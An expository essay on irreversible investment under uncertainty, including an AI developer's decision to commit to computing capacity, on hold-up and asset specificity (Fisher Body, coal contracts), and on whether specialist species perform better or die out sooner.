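*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. When construction is quick, uncertainty reduces investment, as in the basic theory. When construction is slow enough, a little uncertainty increases investment and a lot reduces it. The longer construction takes, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that, in the special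 case where a firm does not discount the future and construction takes longer than a certain time, the firm should build the same amount at the same time as it would if the future were certain.

### Should an AI developer commit to computing capacity years ahead?

AI developers faced this choice in 2025 and 2026, when they signed multi-year computing contracts and spent heavily on data centres. They had to order capacity before they knew how much their customers would want. Suppose the $400 in the last example buys computing capacity that takes two years to build and stays useful for three years after that. The developer will learn in a year whether demand for its models is strong.

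Whether the developer should sign then depends on the cancellation terms. Signing now gains $20 on average if it can leave after paying $100, but loses $40 on average if it must pay the full $400 whatever happens. Without the right to cancel it should not sign, so it should pay up to $20 for that right. The right passes the loss to the data centre's owner, who has reason to charge for it, but doesn't make the data centre any easier to reuse.

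A developer without a right to cancel may be able to resell the capacity. To break even on average, it would have to recover $260 of the $400 after bad news. Its chance of doing so depends on why demand was weak. If customers had moved to a rival's model, the rival would need more computing power and might pay well for it. If customers wanted less AI from everyone, many developers would try to sell at once, and the price would be low. Pindyck describes this problem for the steel plant, and it can affect even processors that any developer could use.

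The risk that rivals will buy up scarce chips, sites or electricity can also make it worthwhile to sign early. If capacity took only a year to build, waiting would be worth $70 and signing now $20, so the developer should wait unless it thinks rivals have more than a 71% chance of taking the capacity first. When capacity takes two years to build, the developer has reason to sign early even without rivals, provided it can cancel.

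Rivals' orders affect the value of the capacity as well as its availability. If several developers order at once, their data centres will open at about the same time, and computing power may by then be cheaper than when they signed. A developer that assumes today's price will last makes the same mistake as the widget firm that ignores new entrants. To value a contract correctly, the developer has to count the capacity its rivals have ordered as well as the capacity already running.

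## Why invest in an asset that only one partner can use?

A developer that gives up its data centre can usually find another developer to take it, though perhaps at a lower price. Other assets have only one natural customer. A supplier that makes a die for one carmaker's door can hardly sell it to another, so it depends on that carmaker long after paying for the die. The carmaker can exploit this by demanding a lower price once the die exists. Economists call it hold-up when one party renegotiates terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take elsewhere.

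Asset specificity is Williamson's term for how specialised an asset is in this sense. It can come from design, as with the die or a boiler that burns one type of coal; from skills that only one employer needs; or from location, as when a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine. Even ordinary equipment can be specific if its owner bought it to serve one very large customer and would have far too much if that customer left.

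### How a buyer can capture the gain

Suppose a supplier can buy tooling for 60 and use it to make parts worth 100 to one buyer. The tooling is worth 10 elsewhere. Ignoring all other costs, the investment would create a gain of 40, so it is worth making.

Now suppose the two firms settle the price only after the supplier has spent 60 on the tooling. If they fail to agree, the supplier has tooling worth 10 and the buyer has nothing. If they agree, they have 100 to share, 90 more than without a deal. Splitting that 90 equally gives the supplier 10 + 45 = 55, less than the 60 it paid. A supplier that foresees this will not buy the tooling, so the buyer loses the 45 it would have received.

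Nothing is uncertain in this example, so the supplier, unlike the widget firm, would gain nothing by waiting for news. Its problem is that it bargains after it has lost its alternatives.

With equal bargaining power, the supplier receives the average of what the tooling is worth with this buyer and what it is worth elsewhere. It would therefore invest if the tooling were worth at least 20 elsewhere instead of 10. The supplier never moves the tooling, but a better alternative raises the price it receives. In the widget example, by contrast, a resale price made no difference unless it was high enough for the firm to want to sell.

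The supplier may also choose a worse tool to strengthen its bargaining position. Suppose a more adaptable tool also costs 60, makes parts worth only 85 to this buyer, and is worth 40 elsewhere. The supplier would receive 62.5, so it would buy this tool. The two firms together would gain 25 instead of the 40 from the specialised tool. The supplier would be protecting itself from its customer, though an outsider might think it was keeping its options open because it was unsure about demand.

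Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, argued that firms fearing opportunism will make investments that are less specific to one partner, to avoid being "locked in". These firms may also pay for standby facilities and larger inventories they would not otherwise need.

Their example is a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 of operating costs and $4,000 for the cost of the press. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The owner is therefore better off staying as long as the publisher pays more than $2,500 a day. Klein and colleagues call the $3,000 difference between this amount and the $5,500 lease the quasi-rent, meaning what an asset earns beyond the amount needed to keep it where it is.

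The publisher may not be able to take all $3,000. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first can push the price down only to about that level, and so can take $2,000. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

Competition before the investment does not remove the danger. Many printers may bid for the publisher's work, but once one of them has installed a press, the others no longer matter much. The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses a day's sales, so the owner could claim the press has broken down or maintenance has become expensive, and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues note that such claims are difficult to disprove in court.

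Klein and colleagues use the importance of speed to explain who owns printing presses. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, but book publishers generally do not, because they plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. Magazine publishers fall in between and usually hire outside printers under long-term contracts. This pattern fits the theory, although Klein and colleagues offer it as an illustration and did not test other explanations.

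### Contracts, ownership and repeated dealing

The buyer and supplier can agree the price before the supplier invests. At a contract price of 80, each would gain 20. But once the supplier has invested, the buyer could still offer less, knowing that a lawsuit is slow and expensive. If suing would cost the supplier 25, it would accept any offer above 55, so it might not recover the 60 it spent on tooling. If suing would cost only 10, the supplier could count on at least 70. A contract can therefore make the investment safe without being perfectly enforceable, as long as it leaves the supplier with more than the tooling cost.

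The buyer could also pay part of the cost in advance. With an advance of 10 and equal bargaining power later, the supplier gains 5 and the buyer 35. The buyer then has to trust the supplier to spend the money on the tooling.

Economists disagree about how far better-designed contracts can solve the problem. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that an option contract can solve it. The seller chooses whether to deliver a fixed quantity, and the buyer's payment depends on that choice. In the tooling example, the supplier could deliver and collect 80, even if the buyer now wanted to pay less. This works only if a court can tell whether the supplier delivered what it promised, which is easy for tonnes of coal but much harder for a part whose design keeps changing.

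Common ownership avoids the argument over price, because one firm owns the tooling and uses the parts. Klein and colleagues assume that as assets become more specific, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of running everything inside one firm. Their prediction that firms will then merge depends on this assumption, which they do not prove.

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract does not settle. If one party acquires this right, the other loses it, so a merger can improve one side's incentives while weakening the other's.

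The supplier in the tooling example could also spend 15 on learning to use the tooling better, which would add 24 to its value with this buyer and 12 to its value elsewhere. If the supplier owns the tooling, it receives half of each gain, or 18 in total, so it invests. If the buyer owns the tooling, the supplier cannot take it elsewhere, so it receives only half of 24, or 12, and does not invest.

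| Cost of the tooling | Total gain if the supplier owns it | Total gain if the buyer owns it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 (the supplier does not invest) | 40 |
| 50 | 59 | 50 |

When the tooling costs 60, the buyer should own it, because otherwise nobody will buy it. When it costs 50, the supplier would buy it anyway, and a takeover by the buyer would only discourage the supplier from improving it.

Large firms have other costs. Managers of an internal division have less reason to keep costs down than an independent supplier does, and may hide that outsiders could do the work more cheaply. A merger also cannot transfer people's skills. Klein and colleagues point out that if only one employee knows how to maintain a machine, that employee can still hold up the machine's owner.

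Firms that expect to deal with each other again may not need a strong contract or a merger. Suppose the supplier must buy new tooling for each order and the agreed price is 80. The buyer gains 20 on every order if it pays that price. If it forces the price down to 55, it gains 45 once, and the supplier never invests for it again. Paying the agreed price is better for the buyer if its discount factor is at least 0.56. At an agreed price of 65, a discount factor of 0.22 is enough, because the buyer has more to lose from ending the relationship. The supplier then gains only 5 an order, but can rely on getting it.

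This remedy fails when both sides know which order will be last. The buyer has no reason to keep its word on that order, so the supplier will not invest for it, and the same reasoning then applies to the order before it.

### Do firms protect specific investments in practice?

Coal is an unusually good test case because a power station beside a mine is a clear example of a specific investment, and American regulators collected details of the contracts. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) studied 277 contracts between mines and electric utilities and found strong support for the view that buyers and sellers commit for longer when specific investments matter more.

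Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, extended the work to 1,914 contracts signed before 1999, averaging 4.4 years in length. They compared contracts for plants at the mine with other contracts, allowing for the quantity of coal and several other features. They also compared contracts signed before and after a 1980 reform that let railways set their own prices and choose their own routes. Cheaper and easier transport gave mines more possible customers and plants more possible suppliers.

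| Coalfield | Contracts for plants beside the mine | Contracts signed after the rail reform |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | 8.5 years longer | 3.2 years shorter |
| Interior | 18.4 years longer | 4.8 years shorter |
| Western | 15.6 years longer | 6.2 years shorter |

Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. The figures for mine-side plants are rough, because only about one contract in a hundred was for such a plant, and the Appalachian and Western estimates are barely distinguishable from zero. The rail result comes only from comparing contracts signed from 1981 onwards with earlier ones, so anything else that changed around that time could have contributed to it.

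Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, dealt with this problem more directly, using the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which made utilities less dependent on particular kinds of coal. Kacker compared changes among utilities that the law affected differently and found that less specificity led to shorter contracts with fixed prices. Kozhevnikova and Lange describe how plants became less dependent, as many operators began blending coals or switching types instead of buying only the coal their boilers were designed for.

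Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found mixed support for the theory in coal contracts from Wyoming's Powder River Basin. Contracts were longer when mines had invested in reserves or utilities had invested in generating units for that coal. But they were shorter when mines had dedicated more capacity to a buyer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contracts were also shorter between firms that had dealt with each other before, which is consistent with repeated dealing taking the place of formal protection.

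Power plants may sign long coal contracts to hedge against uncertain prices as well as to avoid hold-up. The economist Akshaya Jha found that plants facing more uncertain spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) signed longer contracts and paid more for contract coal. According to *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, he estimated that the plants would have saved an average of $2.9 billion a year by buying all their coal on the spot market. Hedging does not explain why plants beside mines have longer contracts than other plants in the same region, so both motives may matter.

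A long contract can leave a buyer stuck with an inefficient supplier. *Contract Duration and the Costs of Market Transactions* models the best contract length as a balance between that cost and the cost of choosing a supplier again. Several economists suspected that the cost of being stuck was large for coal, because rigid contracts might have stopped utilities from adjusting to the sulphur permits introduced by the 1990 law. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports the first evidence against that claim. Utilities may have found their contracts easier to change than the written terms suggested.

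A contract that is easy to change protects an investment less. Joskow found that when coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, mines and plants preferred to honour their contracts rather than renegotiate, break them or go to court. Westinghouse, by contrast, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium on the grounds of "commercial impossibility". Klein and colleagues cite this as an example of how expensive enforcement can be.

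Studies of contract length show how firms protect specific investments, but not whether those investments are worthwhile. Jeffrey Dyer examined this in 1996 by comparing Japanese and American carmakers and their suppliers. Where engineers on both sides had developed more skills specific to the relationship, quality was higher and new models took less time to develop. Where suppliers' plants were closer to the carmaker's, inventory costs were lower. The comparison shows that some firms did well while making highly specific investments in partners they did not own. But it covers only a few carmakers, which differed in many other ways, so it cannot show that specialisation alone produced the better results.

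### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

Economists' most famous example of hold-up involves General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919, GM bought 60% of Fisher Body and agreed to buy almost all of its closed bodies from the company for ten years. The agreement protected Fisher Body, which needed costly dies that only GM could use. In 1926, GM bought the remaining shares.

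In the account by Klein and his co-authors, the contract that protected Fisher Body left GM exposed. Demand for closed cars grew much faster than either side had expected, and the contract's price formula became very favourable to Fisher Body. Fisher Body also refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM could not go elsewhere, so it bought the company. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), Klein described their 1978 article as an extension of Ronald Coase's essay on why firms exist.

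Coase did not accept the extension. In 2000, after examining the historical record, he argued that no hold-up had taken place. He found that Fisher Body had built most of its new plants near GM's and noted that GM already owned most of the company. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued the same year that GM wanted to coordinate production better and to secure the Fisher brothers' talents as executives. Robert Freeland argued that the merger left GM more exposed, because the brothers' knowledge was now essential to the whole company and they could bargain with it. Klein defended his account in later articles.

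The critics have the stronger case on the facts, particularly on the location of the plants. GM's majority stake also makes the story a poor example of conflict between two independent firms, although the Fisher brothers kept half of the voting rights for the first five years. But the theory does not depend on this story, because it also has support from evidence on many coal contracts.

Klein's and Freeland's accounts both fit Grossman and Hart's point that ownership solves one problem and may create another. Klein argues that a contract protecting one party's investment gave that party power over the other, and Freeland argues that the merger did too.

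### How much can a firm recover by selling?

Hold-up and the value of waiting both depend on what an asset would sell for elsewhere. In the widget example, the firm should build at once only if it could later recover more than nine-tenths of the cost. Economists have since tried to measure how much firms actually recover.

Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro (2001) followed equipment from American aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. It sold for far less than it would have cost to replace, even after they allowed for its age. More specialised equipment sold at a larger discount. Other aerospace companies bought a larger share of this equipment than of new equipment, which means much of its value depended on staying within the industry. Closing the plants and selling everything took several years, during which the capital produced little.

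The lemons problem could explain why all second-hand machines sell cheaply, but it does not easily explain why the specialised ones sell for the least. However, the plants closed when military spending was falling, so the companies best able to use the equipment were also cutting back. Pindyck's steel company would face the same problem. A firm that sold while its industry was healthy would probably lose less, though it would have less reason to sell.

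Amir Kermani and Yueran Ma looked at a much wider range of industries. When an American company tries to reorganise in bankruptcy, it has to show its creditors what they would receive if it closed and sold its assets. Kermani and Ma collected these estimates and found that in the average industry, property, plant and equipment would sell for well under half of their value in the company's accounts. Assets that are customised or hard to move would sell for less. These are estimates rather than sale prices, and a company that hopes to survive has some reason to understate them. But they would have to be far too low for a typical factory to recover close to the nine-tenths in the widget example.

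If uncertainty delays investment because investment is hard to reverse, firms whose assets are hard to resell should react to uncertainty more strongly. To test this, Hyunseob Kim and Howard Kung (2017) measured how widely each kind of asset is used across industries. After major political and economic shocks that raised uncertainty, firms with less redeployable assets cut their investment by more.

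The result supports the theory, but it is stronger than the widget example suggests. In that example, a resale price of half the cost helped the firm no more than a resale price of a tenth. One explanation is that most firms own some assets that resell for close to their cost, and the share of these varies between firms. Another is that lenders accept assets as security only if they can sell them. When the future becomes uncertain, a firm with specialised machinery may find it harder to borrow, and may cut investment for lack of money even if it would rather invest now.

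## Do specialised species perform better, and do they die out sooner?

A company that closes a specialised factory can sell the machines, even if it recovers less than half their value, but a species that has adapted to a single food has no equivalent option. If that food disappears, the species must find a substitute, evolve or die out. Biologists call an organism that uses a narrow range of foods or habitats a specialist, and one that uses a wide range a generalist. The width of that range is called niche breadth.

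Biologists have often assumed that generalist species perform worse than specialists at any one task, and many have also assumed that specialists are more likely to go extinct. If both were true, specialising would be like building the steel plant, profitable while conditions lasted and hard to escape when they changed. The evidence supports each assumption in some organisms and contradicts it in others.

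### When is a compromise better than specialising?

In the workshop example, we assumed that the general tool earned 6 and the right specialised tool 10. In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins studied what causes such differences in living things. One body cannot suit two conditions perfectly, so a generalist is a compromise that suits each fairly well. Whether it suits them well enough depends on how different the conditions are.

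Suppose a bird spends half its time eating small seeds and half eating large ones, and each kind of seed has an ideal beak depth. A bird with the ideal beak eats 10 grams an hour. Its intake falls along a bell curve as its beak departs from the ideal, to 6.1 grams at one unit of mismatch, 1.4 at two units and 0.1 at three. (A unit here is one standard deviation of the curve.)

| Distance between the two ideal beaks | Average intake with a beak ideal for one seed | Average intake with a beak halfway between |
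|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 units | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 units | 5.1 | 3.2 |

If the ideals are no more than two units apart, the halfway beak is best. If they are further apart, a beak closer to one of the ideals does better.

The distance also determines how the best beak changes as one kind of seed becomes more common. At one unit, the best beak shifts gradually towards the ideal for the more common seed. At three units, no compromise works well, so the best beak is always close to one of the ideals and switches abruptly when the other seed becomes more common.

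Levins also showed that it matters how an organism meets the different conditions. A bird that eats both seeds every day can make up for a poor hour with a good one. But suppose all the seeds are small one year and large the next, and each bird raises young in proportion to what it eats. The population's growth over the two years then depends on the product of the two intakes, rather than their average. With the ideals three units apart, that product is about 1.1 for a specialist and 10.5 for the halfway beak. The compromise has the lower average intake, yet its population grows more than nine times as much, because a specialist population nearly dies out in the wrong year. (Some organisms deal with such years by producing offspring that differ from one another.)

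### Do generalists pay for their breadth?

The bird example assumes that every beak tolerates the same amount of mismatch. If some birds could tolerate more without eating less of any seed, they would do at least as well as the specialists everywhere, and no bird would gain by specialising. So the case for specialising depends on whether greater breadth reduces performance.

Yeasts are convenient for testing this because a laboratory can measure how fast each one grows on one food at a time. For *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (2024), Opulente, LaBella and colleagues assembled the genomes of 1,154 strains, covering nearly every known species in a group about 400 million years old. They grew 853 of the strains on 18 sources of carbon, such as glucose and lactose. They classed 110 strains as specialists, which used fewer carbon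 sources than chance would explain, and 95 as generalists, which used more. A typical specialist grew on 4 sources and a typical generalist on 12.

The specialists generally grew more slowly than the generalists on the foods they could use, the opposite of what we would expect if being able to use more foods slowed growth. Opulente and colleagues found that 15% of the specialists' growth rates were in the top quarter for that carbon source, compared with 33% of the generalists'. A specialist might excel only on its favourite food, so they repeated the comparison using each strain's single highest growth rate, and the gap widened to 9% against 43%. No specialist was the fastest-growing yeast on any of the 18 carbon sources.

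Yeasts that could use many carbon sources did not tend to use fewer nitrogen sources either. Only one carbon generalist was a nitrogen specialist, and only two carbon specialists were nitrogen generalists, both fewer than expected by chance. *Factors driving metabolic diversity in the budding yeast subphylum* had already found that a yeast able to use one carbon source can often use chemically similar ones. That study recorded only whether each yeast grew, so it could have missed slower growth in yeasts that use more carbon sources. The newer growth rates make such a trade-off less likely.

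Specialists may still have advantages in the wild that do not show up in the laboratory. Opulente and colleagues think trade-offs probably do exist in natural habitats. For example, most strains of the yeast genus *Hanseniaspora* are specialists, yet they outgrow other species, including baker's yeast, on grapes at harvest and early in fermentation. A yeast specialised in a food that was not among the 18 tested would also look like a slow-growing specialist.

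Gubry-Rangin, Aigle and colleagues (2024), in *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change*, found signs of a specialist advantage among soil archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. They classed the archaea by the range of soil acidity in which they live. Across 47 British soils, generalists were more common than specialists except in strongly acid soils (pH 5 or below).

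They then took soil that had been at pH 6 for decades, left some unchanged and made some more acidic. Over the next 30 days, generalists grew more than specialists in the unchanged soil, while specialists grew more in the acidified soil. Being a generalist may therefore slow growth most in harsh conditions. When they made the soil less acidic, the measurements varied too much to show clearly which group grew more.

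### Watching generalists evolve

Because microbes evolve within weeks, experiments can show whether breadth brought a disadvantage when it evolved, which comparisons between living species cannot. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, raised 448 genetically marked lineages of baker's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some lived with a constant level of salt or copper, and others with a level that changed every day.

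Fasanello and colleagues used the lineages from constant conditions as a benchmark. They plotted each lineage's change in performance without stress against its change under high stress, then drew a line connecting the average for lineages that evolved without stress to the average for those that evolved under high stress. A lineage from changing conditions has given up performance for its breadth if it falls below this line, but not if it falls on or above it.

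| Lineages from changing conditions | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line (breadth had a cost) | 58 | 46 |
| Not measurably different from the line | 30 | 34 |
| Above the line (better than the benchmark) | 17 | 8 |

Breadth came with reduced performance in just over half the lineages. Every pattern of changing conditions also produced a few lineages that beat the benchmark, and some of these outperformed specialists in the specialists' own conditions. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions may let populations evolve adaptations that populations in constant conditions rarely reach.

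The generalists' disadvantage has two possible explanations. A mutation that helps in one condition may do harm in the other, which would make the disadvantage hard to avoid. The salt results fit this explanation, because lineages that adapted to constant high salt became worse at growing without it, but lineages that adapted to constant high copper grew no worse in clean conditions. The copper generalists may instead have adapted more slowly because they met high copper only every other day, and they might catch up in a longer experiment.

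A longer experiment could also reveal new trade-offs. *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* describes microbes that evolved on fructose, on galactose or on a mixture of the two. Early on, some populations got better at using galactose without getting worse at using fructose. Later improvements on galactose always came with a loss on fructose. Populations on the mixture produced specialists in each sugar but no generalist. Generalists may therefore give up little performance while they are still poorly adapted, and more as they near the best performance their metabolism allows.

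This cannot fully explain the pattern in wild yeasts, which have had hundreds of millions of years to approach their limits. Opulente and colleagues point to gene loss instead. A yeast's genome has on average about 36 more genes for each additional carbon source it can use, and specialists have repeatedly arisen by losing genes and abilities. A yeast that never encounters a sugar gains nothing from the genes for digesting it, so mutations can destroy those genes without harming the yeast, and its descendants become specialists without getting better at anything.

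### The dead-end hypothesis

A lineage that has lost the genes for using other foods may have difficulty getting them back, which would make specialising irreversible. Biologists call this the dead-end hypothesis. In 1944, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson proposed a related rule, the "survival of the relatively unspecialized". *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) reviewed the evidence for it.

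A lineage could become trapped in specialisation in two ways. If eating many foods makes individuals worse at competing for each one, natural selection favours those that specialise in one food, and their descendants' diets become ever narrower. Alternatively, a specialist lineage accumulates mutations that are harmless in the one place it lives but would be harmful elsewhere.

The hypothesis makes three predictions:

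- Specialists evolve from generalists.
- Their descendants rarely become generalists again.
- Specialists leave few descendant species, because they split into new species less often or go extinct more often.

If all three hold, specialists should appear on a family tree of species as scattered young twigs, with no large branches of their own. Some bark beetles fit this pattern. In the genus *Dendroctonus*, species that feed on a single genus of tree appear only at or near the tips of the family tree.

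Other groups contradict the hypothesis because specialisation did not prevent them from changing. The Nymphalini, a group of butterflies, began as specialists, and some of their descendants became generalists while others specialised in new plants. In Africa, the plant *Dalechampia* depends on specialised resin-collecting insects for pollination. When it spread to Madagascar, which lacked these insects, it came to rely on a wider variety of pollinators.

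### Why do field, fossil and family-tree studies disagree?

Most field studies find that specialists are doing poorly. In Britain, mobile butterflies that live in many habitats have spread north in recent decades, while specialist butterflies have declined. Colles and colleagues describe specialists as endangered at once by small populations, small geographic ranges and few alternative resources.

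The fossil evidence is more mixed. In the review, 10 of 16 studies found that specialised groups died out sooner than others, and four of six found that they were less likely to survive a mass extinction. For example, sea urchins that ate both plants and animals survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous better than those that ate only plants. Studies of diet usually found specialists at a disadvantage, but studies of habitat were evenly divided.

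About 80% of the family-tree studies found that specialist lineages could become generalists again or had survived without doing so, which counts against the dead-end hypothesis. Most of the field studies, however, seem to support it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' methods. A field biologist who sees a rare species only three times will record it in at most three habitats, so rare species can look like specialists when they are not. Palaeontologists often have to infer an animal's diet from its anatomy, and studies that do this are more likely to find specialists at risk than studies with direct evidence of diet. Family-tree studies usually sort species into just two classes, which makes reversals seem easier than they are. Colles and colleagues recalculated the results using only the few studies without these and other known biases.

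| Type of evidence | Time it covers | Share of the less biased studies in which specialists did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Field studies | Decades to a century | 73% |
| Fossils | 100,000 to 100 million years | 45% |
| Family trees | 1 million to 100 million years | 43% |

The gap between the fossil and family-tree evidence almost disappears, but field studies still find specialists at risk much more often than generalists. One reason may be that these studies concentrate on habitats, which people are destroying quickly. Food is often easier to replace. For example, an insect that feeds on one plant may depend on a chemical in its leaves. If so, it can move to another plant that contains the same chemical, which makes it less committed than its narrow diet suggests.

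Colles and colleagues also suggest that some specialists could use other resources but have no need to. An animal with plenty of time can look like a specialist because it searches for the best food instead of eating whatever it finds, as an animal with little time must. If its favourite food becomes scarce, it can broaden its diet. Specialists whose bodies prevent them from using anything else are in much greater danger. A narrow diet therefore does not prove that a species is irreversibly committed to it, just as making one product does not prove that a firm's machines cannot make others.

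### Fossil dogs

Extinct North American dogs provide unusually good evidence on how long specialised species last, because their fossil record is rich and their teeth show how much meat they ate. In 2018, Mairin Balisi and colleagues compared how long these species lasted over a period of 40 million years. Species that ate either very little meat or almost nothing else tended to die out sooner than those with diets in between.

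Both kinds of specialist species were short-lived, so comparing only meat-eaters with the rest would have missed half of this pattern. Balisi and colleagues also found that species found at more fossil sites did not last longer, which makes it less likely that species with middling diets only seem long-lived because they were more widespread. The result is still a correlation within one family of mammals, with diet inferred from anatomy.

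A 2004 paper by Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues suggests why dogs kept specialising anyway. Larger individuals had advantages, so natural selection favoured size. Large predators need large prey to meet their energy needs, so as two major groups of North American dogs grew larger, they came to eat almost nothing but meat. Although larger size helped individuals, it made the groups more vulnerable. Their species then lasted for less time, and both groups eventually died out.

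### Do specialists leave fewer descendants?

Family trees can test the dead-end hypothesis in groups that left few fossils. *Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?* (Day, Hua and Bromham, 2016) applied the same measurements to ten family trees in which specialists had evolved several times. The study compared the ages of the final branches leading to specialists and generalists, the number of species descended from each origin of specialisation, and how clustered the specialists were. It compared the results with what would be expected if specialisation had no effect.

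Two of the ten groups, plants that depend on particular pollinators and flies that depend on particular hosts, showed signs of a dead end. In most of the others, the pattern was indistinguishable from chance. Specialisation may still have an effect in those groups, since most of the trees covered fewer than 60 species and only a strong effect would be visible in so few. The results suggest that some of the earlier disagreement came from researchers using different methods.

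Reversals are hard to count because nobody observed the ancestors. Researchers usually infer whether an ancestor was a specialist from its living descendants, and the inference can go wrong when one type is much more common than the other. Patrik Nosil and Arne Mooers reported in 2005 that most changes reconstructed this way run from the rarer type to the more common one. An evolutionary tree with many specialists may therefore seem to show a strong trend towards specialisation partly because specialists are common in it.

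Colles and colleagues looked for this bias in 15 studies and found a hint of a different one. Every study in which specialists outnumbered generalists concluded that specialisation was not a dead end, while a third of the others concluded that it was. This could be chance, but it is a reason to check the balance of specialists and generalists before trusting a claim about reversals.

### Microbes and birds give conflicting answers

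Some of the sharpest contradictions come from larger family trees, which should give clearer answers. Sriswasdi, Yang and Iwasaki (2017), in *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution*, used genetic samples from 61 environments, such as soil, seawater and the human gut, and grouped similar environments together. They classed a microbe as a specialist if it lived in one group and as a generalist if it lived in five or more.

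They estimated that generalists split into new species 19 times as fast as specialists. Generalist lineages also turned into specialists three times as readily as the reverse. Specialist species went extinct faster than they produced new species, so their numbers would have fallen if generalists had not kept evolving into specialists. These results match all three predictions of the dead-end hypothesis.

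In the model that best fitted Gubry-Rangin and colleagues' data on soil archaea, by contrast, specialists and generalists formed new species at the same rate and went extinct at the same rate. But generalist lineages became specialists at six times the rate that specialist lineages became generalists. That difference alone would eventually make about 86% of lineages specialists, close to the 80% the researchers counted. Specialists can therefore be common without being any better at surviving or forming new species.

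The evidence from birds contradicts the hypothesis more directly. In 2016, Gustavo Burin and colleagues compared birds with different diets, including fruit, seeds, insects, fish and nectar. Omnivores, which eat a mixture, had a lower speciation rate and a higher extinction rate than the others. Burin and colleagues called omnivory a "macroevolutionary sink" because omnivores went extinct faster than they produced new species, and persisted because other birds kept becoming omnivores. They suggested that omnivores lose out because they compete with several kinds of specialist at once.

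In the microbe study, specialists depend on generalist lineages evolving into new specialists, while in the bird study the reverse is true. Both could be right, since a bird's diet and a microbe's range of habitats are different kinds of breadth. But both studies use a method that can show an effect where none exists.

### Estimating extinction from living species

The method compares two types of species by finding the six rates that best explain the family tree of living species. Each type has three rates, which measure how often a species splits in two, goes extinct or changes into the other type. Extinct species are missing from the tree, so the method has to estimate extinction from the timing of the remaining branches.

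Suppose the species in one group split at a rate of 0.2 per million years and go extinct at a rate of 0.1, while those in another split at a rate of 0.1 and never go extinct. Both groups grow by about 10% every million years, so the older parts of their family trees look much the same. The trees differ mainly near the present, where the group with extinctions has extra young branches that have not yet had time to die out.

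These young branches are also the easiest to miss, because biologists may not have collected the species or may not yet recognise two populations as separate species. The problem gets worse if the rates can change over time, because Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell showed in 2020 that infinitely many histories of speciation and extinction then fit the same tree of living species equally well.

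The method can also attribute an effect to the wrong trait. Suppose one group of birds spread through a new mountain range and split into many species, most of which happen to eat insects. The results may suggest that eating insects speeds up speciation, even though the mountains were the cause. Daniel Rabosky and Emma Goldberg tested for this error in 2015 by assigning made-up traits, which had no effect on anything, to real family trees. The results often indicated that these traits affected speciation.

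A better test is to let speciation rates differ between branches for reasons unrelated to the trait, then check whether the trait explains any further differences. Gubry-Rangin and colleagues included models of this kind, and one of them fitted best. A weakness of their result is that 247 of the 338 types of archaea they treated as specialists appeared in only one soil, and some of these may be generalists too rare to be detected elsewhere.

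Sriswasdi and colleagues did not include such models, and their sample was uneven. Their survey classified 9,464 specialists and 759 generalists, but their family tree contained only 545 specialists and 710 generalists. Leaving out so many specialists removes many of the points where specialist lineages split, which makes their speciation look slower than it was. The researchers tested the effect of missing species by removing a random fifth of the tree, and the estimates hardly changed. But random removal affects both types alike, so it cannot correct for a tree that was already missing mostly specialists. The figure of 19 is therefore probably too high, and the true difference could be much smaller.

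Burin and colleagues' bird study uses similar methods, so it should be read with the same caution. Fossils provide direct evidence of extinct species, although the record has gaps. The fossil evidence that dog species with extreme diets disappeared sooner is therefore stronger evidence about extinction than the microbe or bird result.

### A species can die out while its lineage grows

A specialist species may go extinct quickly and still belong to a thriving lineage. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed that this can happen when the climate changes and a species that depends on one habitat survives only in scattered patches of it. The separated populations can no longer interbreed, and some evolve into new species. A generalist can live in the land between the patches, so its populations stay connected. Colles and colleagues note that large mammals with relatively specialised diets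 form new species faster, as Vrba's proposal predicts.

Suppose specialist species last 2 million years on average and generalists 5 million, which gives extinction rates of 0.5 and 0.2 per million years. Suppose also that each specialist species produces new species at a rate of 0.6 per million years and each generalist at 0.25. The number of specialist species then grows by about 10% per million years and the number of generalists by about 5%. After 20 million years, one specialist species has on average about 7.4 living descendant species, and one generalist has about 2.7.

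Specialist lineages are more likely to die out, which the averages don't show. In this example, a specialist species has an 81% chance of leaving no living descendants after 20 million years, compared with 72% for a generalist. The few specialist lineages that survive become large, so a biologist who looks only at living species would see many specialists and might conclude that specialising is safe.

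Conservationists who want to save a particular species should therefore worry more about specialists, even if specialist lineages do well over millions of years. A lineage's long-term success does little to help a butterfly species whose meadow is about to disappear, because new species usually take far longer to form than people take to destroy a habitat.

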